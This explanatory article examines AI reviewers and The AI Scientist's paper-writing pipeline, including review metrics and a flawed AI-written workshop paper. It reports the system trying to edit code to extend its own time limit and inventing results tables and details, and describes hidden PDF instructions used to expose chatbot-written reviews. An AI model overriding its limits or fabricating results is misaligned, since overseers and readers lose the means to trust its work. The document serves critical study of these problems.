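# AI reviewers and flawed papers written by AI scientist systems

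## AI systems that write papers and AI systems that review them

An AI scientist system is software built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that does research with little or no human help. It picks a question, writes code, runs experiments and writes up the results as an academic paper. An AI reviewer is a language model prompted or trained to assess research papers. It usually gives written comments, scores and a recommendation to accept or reject.

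AI systems that write papers and AI systems that review them can form a loop. One program writes a paper and another scores it, and the score determines whether the paper is released, whether the system revises it, or which idea the system tries next. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its partners, does both the writing and the reviewing. The loop is closed when no person reads the paper in between, and the process then depends on whether the AI reviewer can tell papers with sound evidence from papers without it.

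### How a machine-learning paper gets reviewed

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do in other fields. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are three of the main ones, and they are very large. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, count 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026, with 17,886 reviewers; the conference accepted 26.6% of the papers. The procedure is roughly the same at all three:

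1. The authors upload an anonymous PDF. NeurIPS allows nine pages of main text, with references and appendices after it. Code and data go into a separate, optional file.
2. Several reviewers, many of them authors of other submissions, read the paper. Each writes comments and gives scores, including an overall score (from 1 to 6 at NeurIPS and ICML).
3. The authors read the reviews and reply. Reviewers can then change their scores.
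4. An area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the reply and writes a summary, the meta-review, with a decision or a recommendation. Senior area chairs help to settle borderline cases.

Reviewers judge a paper mainly by its text, tables and plots. NeurIPS and ICLR do not require them to read the supplementary material, though ICLR suggests checking it before asking the authors questions. ICML expects reviewers to read the body of the paper but not necessarily the appendices. So reviewers seldom examine a paper's artifacts (its code, data, raw results and run logs) and mostly take the authors' word that the experiments happened as described.

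Reviewers may check even the text fairly lightly. ICML reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and those who choose 3 or lower are stating that "Math/other details were not carefully checked". The average confidence at ICML 2026 was about 3.6, according to figures from Kim and colleagues.

### Rejected, unsound and fabricated papers

A paper is unsound when its evidence does not support its claims, whether because of error, omission or fabrication. ICML reviewers score soundness separately from significance, and the conference tells them that a paper can be correct and rigorous but contribute little.

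A rejected paper is not necessarily unsound. On the NeurIPS scale, a score of 3, "borderline reject", goes to a "technically solid paper" whose weaknesses outweigh its merits. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, points out that a committee may reject a paper because its method was flawed or because a well-designed experiment failed to support the hypothesis. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list low agreement between reviewers and failure to detect major errors among the well-known problems of human review. Acceptance doesn't show that a paper is sound either. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw and only one of 79 human reviews identified it.

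A fabricated paper reports experiments that were never run. ICLR (2025) forbids authors to fabricate or falsify data, with or without a language model's help. Every fabricated paper is unsound under the definition above, because invented results can't support its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. But many unsound papers contain no fabrication. Their authors ran real experiments but compared against a baseline that was too weak, let test data leak into training, or left out the runs that went badly. Fabrication is especially hard to detect from the text, because whoever invents a results table can make it consistent.

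Studies of AI reviewers use all three categories as their standard of a "bad" paper, so their results mean different things. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models, since superseded, reviewed 137 papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than 25% of its submissions. This is good evidence that the models were more lenient than a human committee, although the conference's acceptance rate for those 137 papers may have differed from its overall rate. The experiment doesn't show how many unsound papers the models accepted, because a paper rejected by a committee is not necessarily unsound.

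### Finding a flaw and acting on it

A reviewer can spot a flaw and still recommend acceptance. Conference forms have separate entries for the written comments, the soundness rating and the overall recommendation, and it is often fine for these to be inconsistent. Human reviewers often accept papers with minor flaws, and they should. The inconsistency is more serious when the comments question whether the results are genuine. A review that raises such doubts about a paper's integrity but still gives it a passing score is a concern-acceptance conflict. A program that reads only the score would let the paper through, even though someone reading only the comments would credit the reviewer with catching the problem.

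Describing a reviewer therefore takes more than one number. The table below gives an example with an imaginary AI reviewer and ten invented papers. Papers A to F are sound, and papers G to J each contain one planted error serious enough that the paper should be rejected. A planted error is a mistake or deletion that researchers insert to test whether a reviewer finds it.

| Paper | Real errors in it | Errors the reviewer reports | Verdict |
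|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | none | none | accept |
| E | none | one, mistaken | accept |
| F | none | one, mistaken | reject |
| G | one | one, correct | reject |
| H | one | one, correct | accept |
| I | one | one, mistaken | accept |
| J | one | none | accept |

Two of the measures count errors:

- **Detection rate** (also called recall) is the share of known errors that the reviewer reports. There are four real errors and the reviewer reports those in G and H, so the rate is 2 out of 4, or 50%.
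- **Precision** is the share of the reviewer's reported errors that are real. The reviewer reports five errors, of which two are real, so precision is 40%.

The other two count papers:

- **False acceptance rate** is the share of papers that should be rejected, by a stated standard, that the reviewer accepts. Here that is H, I and J out of four, or 75%.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of good papers accepted (5 of 6, or 83%) and the share of bad papers rejected (1 of 4, or 25%). It comes to 54%.

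The reviewer missed half of the errors, but its false acceptance rate is 75% because it found the mistake in Paper H and passed the paper anyway.

Balanced accuracy is less simple than plain accuracy, but it distinguishes this reviewer from one that accepts every paper without reading it. Both give the right verdict on six papers out of ten, because six of the ten papers are sound. Balanced accuracy is 50% for the accept-everything reviewer, the same as for a coin flip, and only slightly higher for ours.

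Detection rate and precision can each mislead on their own. A reviewer that flags every sentence would have a perfect detection rate and terrible precision. Precision is also hard to measure on real papers. If researchers count only the errors they planted, finding a genuine mistake that nobody planted lowers a reviewer's precision, so someone has to check the extra reports by hand.

### How much reviewing AI already does

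Some conferences now openly commission AI reviews. King and Worthington note that AAAI-26, for instance, added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Much more AI reviewing happens unofficially, when a human reviewer uses a chatbot to do some or all of the work. The figure usually cited is that AI wrote the entire text of 21% of the roughly 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026.

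Both numbers appear in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), which draws on a report by Miryam Naddaf in *Nature*. The 21% comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had grown suspicious of reviews he received and offered a bounty for an analysis. ICLR posts its reviews publicly, so Pangram could run its detector on all of them. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reports 15,899 fully AI-generated reviews and some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Emi gives the total only as 70,000, but 15,899 is nearly 23% of that, so the total must have been closer to 75,800 for the 21% to be right. ICLR later put its own count at 76,139.

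The estimate therefore rests on a text detector, and on one whose maker has an interest in the result. As a control, Emi ran the same detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. There is also an independent test. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier, had language models produce new reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input, and ran five detectors on the lot. On the harder part of the set, with newer models and more varied prompts, Pangram labelled as "AI":

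- none of the purely human reviews,
- 97% to 99% of the reviews that a model wrote with no human input,
- 92.6% of the reviews that a model expanded from a human reviewer's key points,
- 3.1% of the human reviews that a model had merely polished.

The third result matters most for interpreting the 21% estimate. If a reviewer read the paper, noted its main problems and had a chatbot turn the notes into prose, the review would probably be classified as "fully AI-generated". Saha and colleagues conclude that the estimate likely includes such reviews. Language models seem to have written most of the wording in about a fifth of ICLR's reviews, but it is much less certain how often they also formed the judgment.

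Emi thinks reviewers often used AI for more than wording, because scores rose with the amount of AI in a review, and using it only for wording should not have affected them. This is suggestive, but reviewers who rely on AI may simply be more generous, or may have had different papers. A randomized trial by Kim and colleagues at ICML 2026 provides a partial check. The organisers randomly assigned some papers to a policy that banned language models in reviewing and others to one that allowed limited use. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviewers under both policies used AI, which dilutes any effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that letting reviewers use AI raises scores.

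ICML reviewers' own accounts are more direct evidence of AI use than a detector can give. In an anonymous survey in July 2026, after reviewing had ended, 50.5% of 1,311 reviewers told Kim and colleagues that they had used a language model while reviewing. Among those under the ban, 22.5% said they had used one. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use models to understand papers and polish text, but not to draft reviews or critique papers. Even so, 16.2% of the reviewers under it reported drafting an outline or parts of a review with a model, and 14.8% reported using one to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. These are volunteers' answers about rule-breaking, and the organisers had excluded the people they caught, so the true rates could well be higher. The organisers caught people by hiding instructions in the PDFs that made a chatbot insert telltale phrases into its review.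 According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, this method identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI.

Emi also found several hundred fully AI-generated papers among the ICLR submissions, and they scored lower on average than human-written ones. A detector cannot show whether an AI scientist system did the research or a person did it and had a chatbot write the paper.

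Each ICLR paper received about four reviews, and about a fifth of all reviews were AI-written. If those had been distributed at random, around 60% of papers would have received at least one, but only about one in 500 would have received only AI-written reviews. By this rough estimate, perhaps one of the several hundred AI-written papers was reviewed entirely by AI, and a human area chair would still have made the decision.

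## How The AI Scientist writes a paper and scores it

Sakana AI and its university partners have described The AI Scientist in three papers. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented a program that modified human-written code and produced papers for less than $15 each. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for human-written code and added a more elaborate way of running experiments. The current account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in March 2026 and covers both versions and a new AI reviewer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) is a longer text of the same paper, with the authors in a different order and the prompts and settings in a supplement.

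The system does only machine-learning research, where an experiment is usually a computer program. It has two modes. In the template-based mode, which dates from 2024, a person supplies a small working program, such as one that trains a little language model on Shakespeare, and the system looks for something to investigate by changing it. In the template-free mode, a person supplies only a topic. In both modes, the system generates ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it without needing a person to step in. Work moves forward when it passes certain checks, most of which test whether a program ran without crashing or whether a language model approved of something.

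### Ideas and the novelty search

In the template-based mode, a run begins with one or two sample ideas, and a language model adds more until there are about fifty. The model receives the whole list, which the researchers call an archive, each time so that it can avoid repeating ideas. Each entry has a title, an experiment plan, and the model's own ratings of the idea's interest, feasibility and novelty from 1 to 10. Nothing checks these ratings, and Lu and colleagues observed in 2024 that models tend to rate their own ideas too highly.

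The model checks novelty separately by searching Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds. Each query returns the ten best matches with their abstracts. The model then declares the idea novel or not, and the system discards those that are not. Under the rule in the prompt, an idea is novel if the model has searched sufficiently and found no paper that overlaps with it significantly, so an unoriginal idea can pass if a poor search misses the earlier work.

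The model that proposes an idea also judges whether it is new. On one of the 2024 templates, Claude Sonnet 3.5 passed 49 of its 51 ideas, GPT-4o passed 41 of 51 and Llama 3.1 405B passed 31 of 51. Lu and colleagues warned that these figures are hard to compare because each model judged its own ideas. For the same reason, Claude's figure is weak evidence that 49 of its ideas were new. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the system can fail to detect that others have already explored an idea, and write a whole paper on it.

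The template-free mode starts from something closer to a grant proposal, with a hypothesis, related work, planned experiments and likely risks. The model searches the literature while drafting the proposal, so it can change the idea in response to what it finds. This is probably better than checking for similar papers at the end, but a search that finds none still counts as evidence that none exist.

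### Experiments in the template-based mode

Aider, a coding assistant that uses a language model to edit programs, plans up to five experiments and runs them one after another. If the program crashes or takes longer than two hours, Aider receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. After each experiment, it writes notes in a journal, which are used for later experiments and the paper.

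The system thus checks that the code finishes, but not that it does what the idea describes. In the researchers' own case study, the system proposed an image-generating network (tested on simple two-dimensional shapes) with one branch for overall structure and another for fine detail. The second branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input. The code did enlarge the input, but then used only the first two dimensions of the result, the same number as in the original input. The program ran and the results mostly improved, so nothing in the pipeline caught the mistake.

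Yamada and colleagues report that when experiments ran too long, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit.

### Experiments in the template-free mode

Here the system keeps a branching set of attempts instead of a single sequence of edits. Each attempt is a node in a tree, and holds a program, the plan behind it, the results, the plots and any comments from other models. The work is split between several models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken:

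| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Proposing ideas and criticising code | OpenAI's o3 |
| Planning and programming experiments | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Examining plots, choosing which experiment to develop, summarising results | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Writing the paper | a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 |
| Reviewing the paper | OpenAI's o4-mini |

The search has four stages:

1. Preliminary investigation, which produces a simple working version of the experiment.
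2. Hyperparameter tuning, which adjusts settings such as the learning rate and the length of training.
3. The research agenda, meaning the experiments that actually test the idea.
4. Ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to find out what it contributes.

Within each stage, Claude writes a program and the system runs it for up to an hour. If the program fails, the system labels the node "buggy". If it finishes, the system plots the results and GPT-4o checks the plots. Nodes with unclear labels, a missing legend or a misleading chart are also marked buggy. The system then picks several nodes to develop in parallel. Sometimes it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise GPT-4o chooses the most promising node based on its performance figures, the course of training and the quality of the plots. At the end of the stage, a language model picks the best node,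 and the next stage starts from it. For the papers that the team later sent to a workshop, the limit was 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others.

"Non-buggy" means only that the program finished and GPT-4o flagged no problems with the charts. A program that accidentally trained on its test data could easily get this label.

In the code critique, which is more thorough, a model gets the hypothesis, the program, the numerical results and the comments on the plots, and names the biggest problem. The system tries to fix that problem in the next node. This is the best chance in the pipeline to notice that an experiment doesn't test what it should. But a node can count as non-buggy whatever problem the model names, and the prompt for finding problems includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", on the grounds that rigor comes later.

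The later steps are mainly replication. According to Yamada and colleagues in 2025, the system reruns the best experiments of each stage with different random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the chance elements of training) and reports the average and the spread. This guards against a result that depended on one lucky run, but not against leaked test data or an unfair baseline, because every rerun has the same fault.

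Such faults matter more in a system that selects for good results, since some mistakes improve the results. Yamada and colleagues describe a common one in the template-based mode: in language-modelling experiments, the code lets the model see some of the text it is supposed to predict, which makes the scores deceptively good.

The rules for moving on to the next stage don't require much either. Stage 1 ends when the code runs, and stages 3 and 4 end when the computing budget runs out. According to the *Nature* text, stage 2 ends when training has stabilized and the code has run on at least two datasets. But according to the supplement, the code must also beat a baseline on measures that a language model chose just after the idea was generated.

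An example run in the supplement suggests that beating the baseline is at most a loose requirement. The run tested a penalty meant to stop an image classifier from relying on colour, and measured accuracy on whichever group of images the classifier handled worst (worst-group accuracy). By the end of stage 2, this was 95.4% with the penalty and 94.4% without it on coloured digits. On coloured pictures of clothing, it was 31.1% with the penalty and 31.5% without it. The run still continued to stage 3, which is reasonable for an uncertain idea, but it means that reaching the later stages is not evidence that an idea works.

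### From results to a finished paper

In the template-free mode, one model condenses the journal into summaries, and another writes the paper from these summaries, the plots and the code that drew them, rather than from the raw results.

The summary can already contain a mistaken interpretation. In the run about colour, the summary of stage 1 lists four key numbers for the new method and none for the standard method. One is a worst-group accuracy of 69.6%, which the comment beside it calls a "significant improvement", although two other runs of the new method had reached about 95%. A writer that relied on the comment would repeat a claim that those numbers do not support.

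In the template-based mode, Aider fills in a blank conference template section by section. It then runs up to 20 rounds of searches on Semantic Scholar for work to cite and makes up to five attempts to fix compilation errors. In the template-free mode, a reasoning model writes the whole paper in one go, then revises it several times using formatting warnings and GPT-4o's comments on the figures.

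For this second check of the figures, GPT-4o receives the image, the caption, the abstract and the sentences that mention the figure. It can detect that a caption doesn't match its plot, or that the same figure appears in both the main text and the appendix. It doesn't receive the data, so it can't check whether the plot shows the right data.

The researchers guard against invented results mainly by telling the model not to include results that aren't in the logs and by asking it during revision whether the draft contains any. Early versions made up entire tables of ablation results when they had no data for them, and Yamada and colleagues report that explicit prompting reduced the problem. The system still invents smaller details. For example, the paper on the two-branch network named the wrong model of graphics processor, which the system had no way to determine.

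The researchers checked that paper's main table against the logs by hand, and every number matched. But the paper reported a "3.3% improvement" on one dataset where the error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093. A reviewer who reads closely could catch this, since both numbers are in the text, but the shortcut in the code is much harder to find from the paper alone.

The template-free process takes from several hours to more than 15. The finished PDF then goes to the reviewer.

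### The Automated Reviewer

The Automated Reviewer is o4-mini with a set of prompts. The system prompts it to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious conference and gives it the 2022 NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and the paper. The reviewer returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and ethical concerns, followed by scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and confidence, an overall score from 1 to 10, and a decision to accept or reject.

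The model reviews each paper five times, then acts as the area chair and combines the reviews into one with a final decision. The researchers prompt it to make a "critical and cautious" decision that finds consensus. All five reviews come from the same model and prompt, so they differ only through randomness in text generation. In the researchers' tests, five reviews instead of one raised balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.77, with a margin of error of about 0.1 on each figure.

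The reviewer receives only the raw text that a program extracts from the PDF, so it never sees the plots. The researchers tried adding a model that could look at the figures, but balanced accuracy did not improve, and they left it out. The reviewer doesn't search the literature, so it can judge originality only from what o4-mini learned in training. It also doesn't receive the code, data or logs that the system has just produced. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted a fair comparison with human reviewers, who usually judge the finished paper, and suggest that logs could improve later versions.

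This makes the review a weaker check than it could be. The o3 critique during the experiments has access to the program, while the reviewer at the end has only the paper's description of it. In 2024, an earlier version of the reviewer, built on GPT-4o, assessed the paper on the two-branch network. It rejected the paper with a score of 5 and raised sensible concerns about the simple datasets and the amount of computation required. It missed the mistake, although it asked for more detail on the step that contained it, the enlarging of the input. The researchers write that the reviewer only partly captured the paper's true shortcomings.

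### Testing the reviewer against human decisions

Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on papers that had been through human review at ICLR, whose decisions are public, and counted how often it agreed with those decisions. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. The other came from 2025, after o4-mini's training cutoff, and the statistics in the supplement imply that it also had about 1,000 papers.

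The human figures come from a different conference. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers had two separate committees judge 882 of that year's submissions. Lu and colleagues left out withdrawn papers, treated one committee's decisions as correct and scored the other committee against them. Of the remaining 764 papers, both committees accepted 99, both rejected 462, the first alone accepted 107 and the second alone accepted 96. The second committee therefore accepted 96 of the 558 papers that the first rejected, a false acceptance rate of 0.17, and rejected 107 of the 206 that the first accepted, a false rejection rate of 0.52.

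The main results are these:

| Reviewer and papers | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 score | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Rejecting every paper, ICLR 2025 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

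On the 2025 papers, the reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as the human committee. Its false positive rate is almost exactly the committee's false negative rate, and vice versa.

The last row makes it possible to work out what this means in practice. Rejecting every 2025 paper is right 56% of the time, so out of 100 papers in that set, ICLR rejected 56 and accepted 44. Applying the error rates gives:

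| | Of the 44 ICLR accepted | Of the 56 ICLR rejected | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer accepts | 37 | 29 | 66 |
| A committee with the NeurIPS error rates accepts | 21 | 10 | 31 |

The Automated Reviewer accepts about 66 papers, including about 29 that human reviewers rejected. The human committee accepts fewer than half as many, including about 10 that a second committee would have rejected, but it also rejects 23 that the second committee accepted.

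The Automated Reviewer correctly classifies 83% of accepted papers and 48% of rejected ones, while the human committee correctly classifies 48% of accepted papers and 83% of rejected ones. Both have a balanced accuracy of about 66%, because balanced accuracy averages the two rates and doesn't show which is higher.

The sample also makes the reviewer look a little better than it is. According to Lu and colleagues, ICLR's main conference accepted 32% of papers in 2025, compared with 44% in the sample. If humans accepted 32 of every 100 papers and the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, it would accept about 62, and more than half of those (35) would be papers that the humans had rejected.

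The reviewer's leniency does little harm to an author who wants comments on a draft. It is a bigger problem when the reviewer filters the output of a system that can produce papers at $15 each, because the system can cheaply replace a paper that was wrongly rejected, while anyone relying on the filter receives the papers it wrongly accepts.

In its announcement of the *Nature* paper, Sakana AI wrote that the results suggest the reviewer "is as reliable as human reviewers" at scoring new papers. It gave the 69% balanced accuracy for the older papers and noted that the F1 score was higher than that of human reviewers, but did not mention the false acceptance rate.

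The F1 score is weaker evidence than it looks because it rises when accepted papers make up more of the sample. It combines the share of the reviewer's accepted papers that humans also accepted with the share of human-accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted. A program that accepted everything would score 0.61 on the 2025 set, compared with 0.67 for the Automated Reviewer and 0.49 for the human committee. Most of the gap between the Automated Reviewer and the humans could therefore come from the proportion of accepted papers in the sample.

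### How much of the leniency is a setting

The high false acceptance rate isn't a fixed property of the model. In a smaller test of a single review by o4-mini, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt on what to do when uncertain:

| Prompt | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Reject if uncertain | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
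| Accept if uncertain | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

With the instruction to reject, the reviewer makes errors much like the human committee's and still finds somewhat more of the accepted papers. Yamada and colleagues concluded that neither instruction brought a meaningful improvement and kept the standard prompt. They are right if the goal is balanced accuracy, but the instruction to reject cut the false acceptance rate from 0.45 to 0.18, which is a very large improvement if the goal is to keep bad papers out.

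The choice of model has just as much influence. With the same prompts, GPT-4o accepted 3% of the papers that humans had rejected and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74%. In the 2024 tests Sonnet accepted 95%, and Lu and colleagues had to raise its pass mark to 8 out of 10 to get usable decisions. They chose GPT-4o as that year's reviewer, with a pass mark of 6. On 500 papers from ICLR 2022 it had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, a false acceptance rate of 0.31 and a false rejection rate of 0.39. Balanced accuracy barely changed between the 2024 preprint and the *Nature* paper, but the reviewer's errors shifted heavily towards false acceptances.

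An "accept" from an AI reviewer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and the pass mark. For example, the Automated Reviewer also scored the system's three workshop submissions, which human reviewers judged. It placed all three below the pass mark with its usual prompt, but placed one above it after the researchers adjusted the prompt to workshop standards.

### Problems with the comparison

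Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the human and AI figures come from different pools of papers. They argue that no better comparison was available, because ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions and the NeurIPS experiment is the only recent one with two committees.

The difference probably exaggerates the gap in false acceptances, because the NeurIPS committees accepted only about a quarter of the papers, and a committee that accepts more papers will also accept more that another committee would reject. If a human committee accepted 44% of papers, as ICLR did in the 2025 sample, and kept the same balanced accuracy, its false acceptance rate would be roughly 0.30. The reviewer's rate of 0.52 is still clearly higher, even allowing for its margin of error of 0.10.

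Contamination is another possible problem, because the decisions on older papers were public and o4-mini may have seen some of them in training. The researchers therefore tested the 2025 papers separately. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.66, a drop small enough to be chance. They take it as a sign that contamination may exist but has little effect.

Yamada and colleagues mention another bias in the supplement. For the ICLR papers, the AI reviewer saw the final versions of accepted papers but the original submissions of rejected ones. The final versions included revisions made in response to reviews, while the human reviewers had decided on the unrevised versions. The researchers expect the effect to be slight, but it should make accepted and rejected papers easier to tell apart, so the AI reviewer may do worse on unrevised papers, whether written by people or by an AI scientist system.

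The test's most important limitation is that it measures agreement with human decisions, not whether papers are sound. In the NeurIPS experiment, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the area chairs involved in such disagreements, and in 48% of the answers the chairs described the paper as borderline and saw no real dispute. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted were eventually rejected for a fatal flaw.

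So the 29 papers in the calculation are not necessarily unsound, and some of the 37 that both the reviewer and the humans accepted may contain errors that neither noticed. Even a reviewer that matched every human decision could miss all the flaws that people miss.

The test papers were also human-written, and a reviewer's leniency towards them may not carry over to papers from The AI Scientist. Some evidence suggests that it doesn't. In 2024 the GPT-4o reviewer gave Claude Sonnet 3.5's papers on the image-generation template an average of 3.8 and a top score of 6, the pass mark. In the *Nature* supplement, the new reviewer gave what looks like the same batch, give or take a paper, an average of 3.0 and a top score of 4.

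## AI-written papers at two real venues

The tests described so far measured AI reviewers on papers by human researchers. In 2025, two groups put AI-written papers through review at real venues. The first venue, an ICLR workshop, used only human reviewers, so the result shows what an AI-written paper can get past people, not how AI reviewers would do. At the second, the Agents4Science conference, three AI reviewers scored every paper and people then judged the highest-scoring ones.

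### The ICLR workshop trial

Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, and they mostly take preliminary work. Sakana AI and its partners chose "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning that welcomes negative results. ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia all gave their approval. The trial worked like this:

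- The team submitted three papers from the template-free version of The AI Scientist. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in total.
- Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-written but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers.
- The team would withdraw all three papers after review, whatever the outcome, because researchers had not yet agreed on rules for publishing such work.

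One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short. The organisers never wrote a meta-review because the paper was due to be withdrawn. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) concedes that the organisers could in theory have rejected it at that stage. According to Yamada and colleagues, the organisers later told the team that they would have accepted it "in all likelihood". That is believable, since the workshop accepted about 70% of papers (roughly 30 out of 43) and this one ranked around 19th.

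### How people chose the three papers

Nobody edited the code, results or text of the three papers, but people did choose which outputs to keep at every stage. Yamada and colleagues give these counts in the supplement:

| Paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (passed) | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
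| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The three papers came from 161 ideas and 37 write-ups, though the team's 2025 report put the number of ideas at about forty. The team dropped ideas that didn't suit the workshop, experiments whose code crashed or didn't match the hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations or repeated figures. People checked whether the code matched the hypothesis, a step the pipeline itself does poorly.

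Yamada and colleagues argue that the selection only saved money and reviewers' time, because the system would have produced the same papers anyway, along with many worse ones. They wanted to know whether it could write at least one paper that would pass review, not how often it does. The defence is fair for that question, but the trial shows little about the system's typical output, which is what matters to anyone who wants to run it without a person choosing the best drafts.

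The selection was also fairly loose. The label-noise paper went to the workshop with two faults the filter was supposed to remove: question marks in place of the citations for its three main datasets, and an appendix that repeated figures from the main text.

### The paper that passed

The successful paper is called "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization". Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who has learned to work out 3+4 and 7\*2 should be able to work out 3\*2 without having seen it.

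The paper describes training an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running internal summary called the hidden state. The network reads an arithmetic expression and predicts the answer. Training normally minimises the error in the answer, L_main. The paper adds a penalty, L_comp, for abrupt changes in the hidden state:

L_total = L_main + λ · L_comp

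L_comp is the average of ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖² over the expression, where h(t) is the hidden state after symbol t. The weight of the penalty is λ. Making the hidden state change gradually was intended to help the model build up its answer from the parts of the expression.

According to the paper, the system trained the network on 1,000 random expressions and tested it on 200 "not seen during training". The network got about 84% right without the penalty. Raising λ made the hidden state smoother but didn't improve accuracy, and sometimes reduced it. The paper concludes that this kind of penalty may not be enough to produce compositional generalization.

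The system's original proposal was much more ambitious. It included two standard benchmarks, machine translation, and a comparison with rival methods, none of which made it into the paper.

### What its makers found wrong with it

The team then went through the paper and its code and published their comments. These are the main problems, with a judgement of whether someone reading only the PDF could have noticed them:

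| Problem | Visible in the PDF? |
|---|---|
| Many test expressions also appear in the training data | Only as a hint |
| The penalty acts on a different part of the network from the one described | No |
| The text calls a model with an added attention layer similar to the baseline, but the plot shows it doing far better, at 100% | Yes, in the appendix |
| The text gives a test accuracy of 84%, but the plot beside it stops at about 40% | Yes |
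| A caption describes falling accuracy, but the plot shows rising loss | Yes |
| The paper credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of its 1997 inventors | Yes, to a reader who knows the field |
| The paper lists some settings wrongly, such as a dropout rate of 0.2 where the system used 0.3 | No |

The first two are the most serious. The program that generated the data randomly picked two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator, and never checked whether a test expression was already in the training set. Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times and report that, on average, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

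The true overlap is probably close to 100%. With two operators, as in their check, only 162 expressions are possible, and 1,000 random draws will include nearly all of them. Even with all four basic operators there are only 324, and the training set would cover about 95% of them. The 57% figure may come from counting each repeated expression once, because 200 random test draws contain about 115 distinct expressions, which is 57% of 200.

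A test made up largely of familiar expressions can't measure how well a network handles new ones, so the 84% mostly reflects how well the network had fitted its training data.

A suspicious reader could have partly detected the problem from the PDF. The examples are "3+4" and "7\*2", and single digits with four operators give only 400 expressions of that form, so 1,000 different ones plus 200 new ones is impossible. But the paper also mentions nested expressions, which would have made the numbers plausible. Only the code shows that the experiments had no nesting.

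The second problem is that the code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the symbols before the LSTM processes them, instead of to the hidden state, as in the paper's equation. So the paper reports the failure of a method that the system didn't try.

The team writes that the overlap could affect the reliability of the results, but still calls the paper "technically sound" and gives it 5 out of 10 by workshop standards and 4 by conference standards. It is hard to agree that the paper is sound, because the experiment tested the wrong penalty, mostly on data the model had already seen in training, and so doesn't support the paper's conclusion.

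### What the human reviewers noticed

Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. Neither review mentions any of the problems in the table.

The reviewer who gave a 7 was fairly confident (4 out of 5) and liked the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state. The paper does describe its method that way, but the code did something different. The reviewer also complained that the paper tested only an LSTM, although the appendix covers a simpler network and the version with attention. The reviewer probably hadn't read the appendix, which contains the clearest contradiction between text and plot.

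The other published review gave a 6 with a confidence of 2, which on the workshop's form means the reviewer quite likely "did not understand central parts of the paper".

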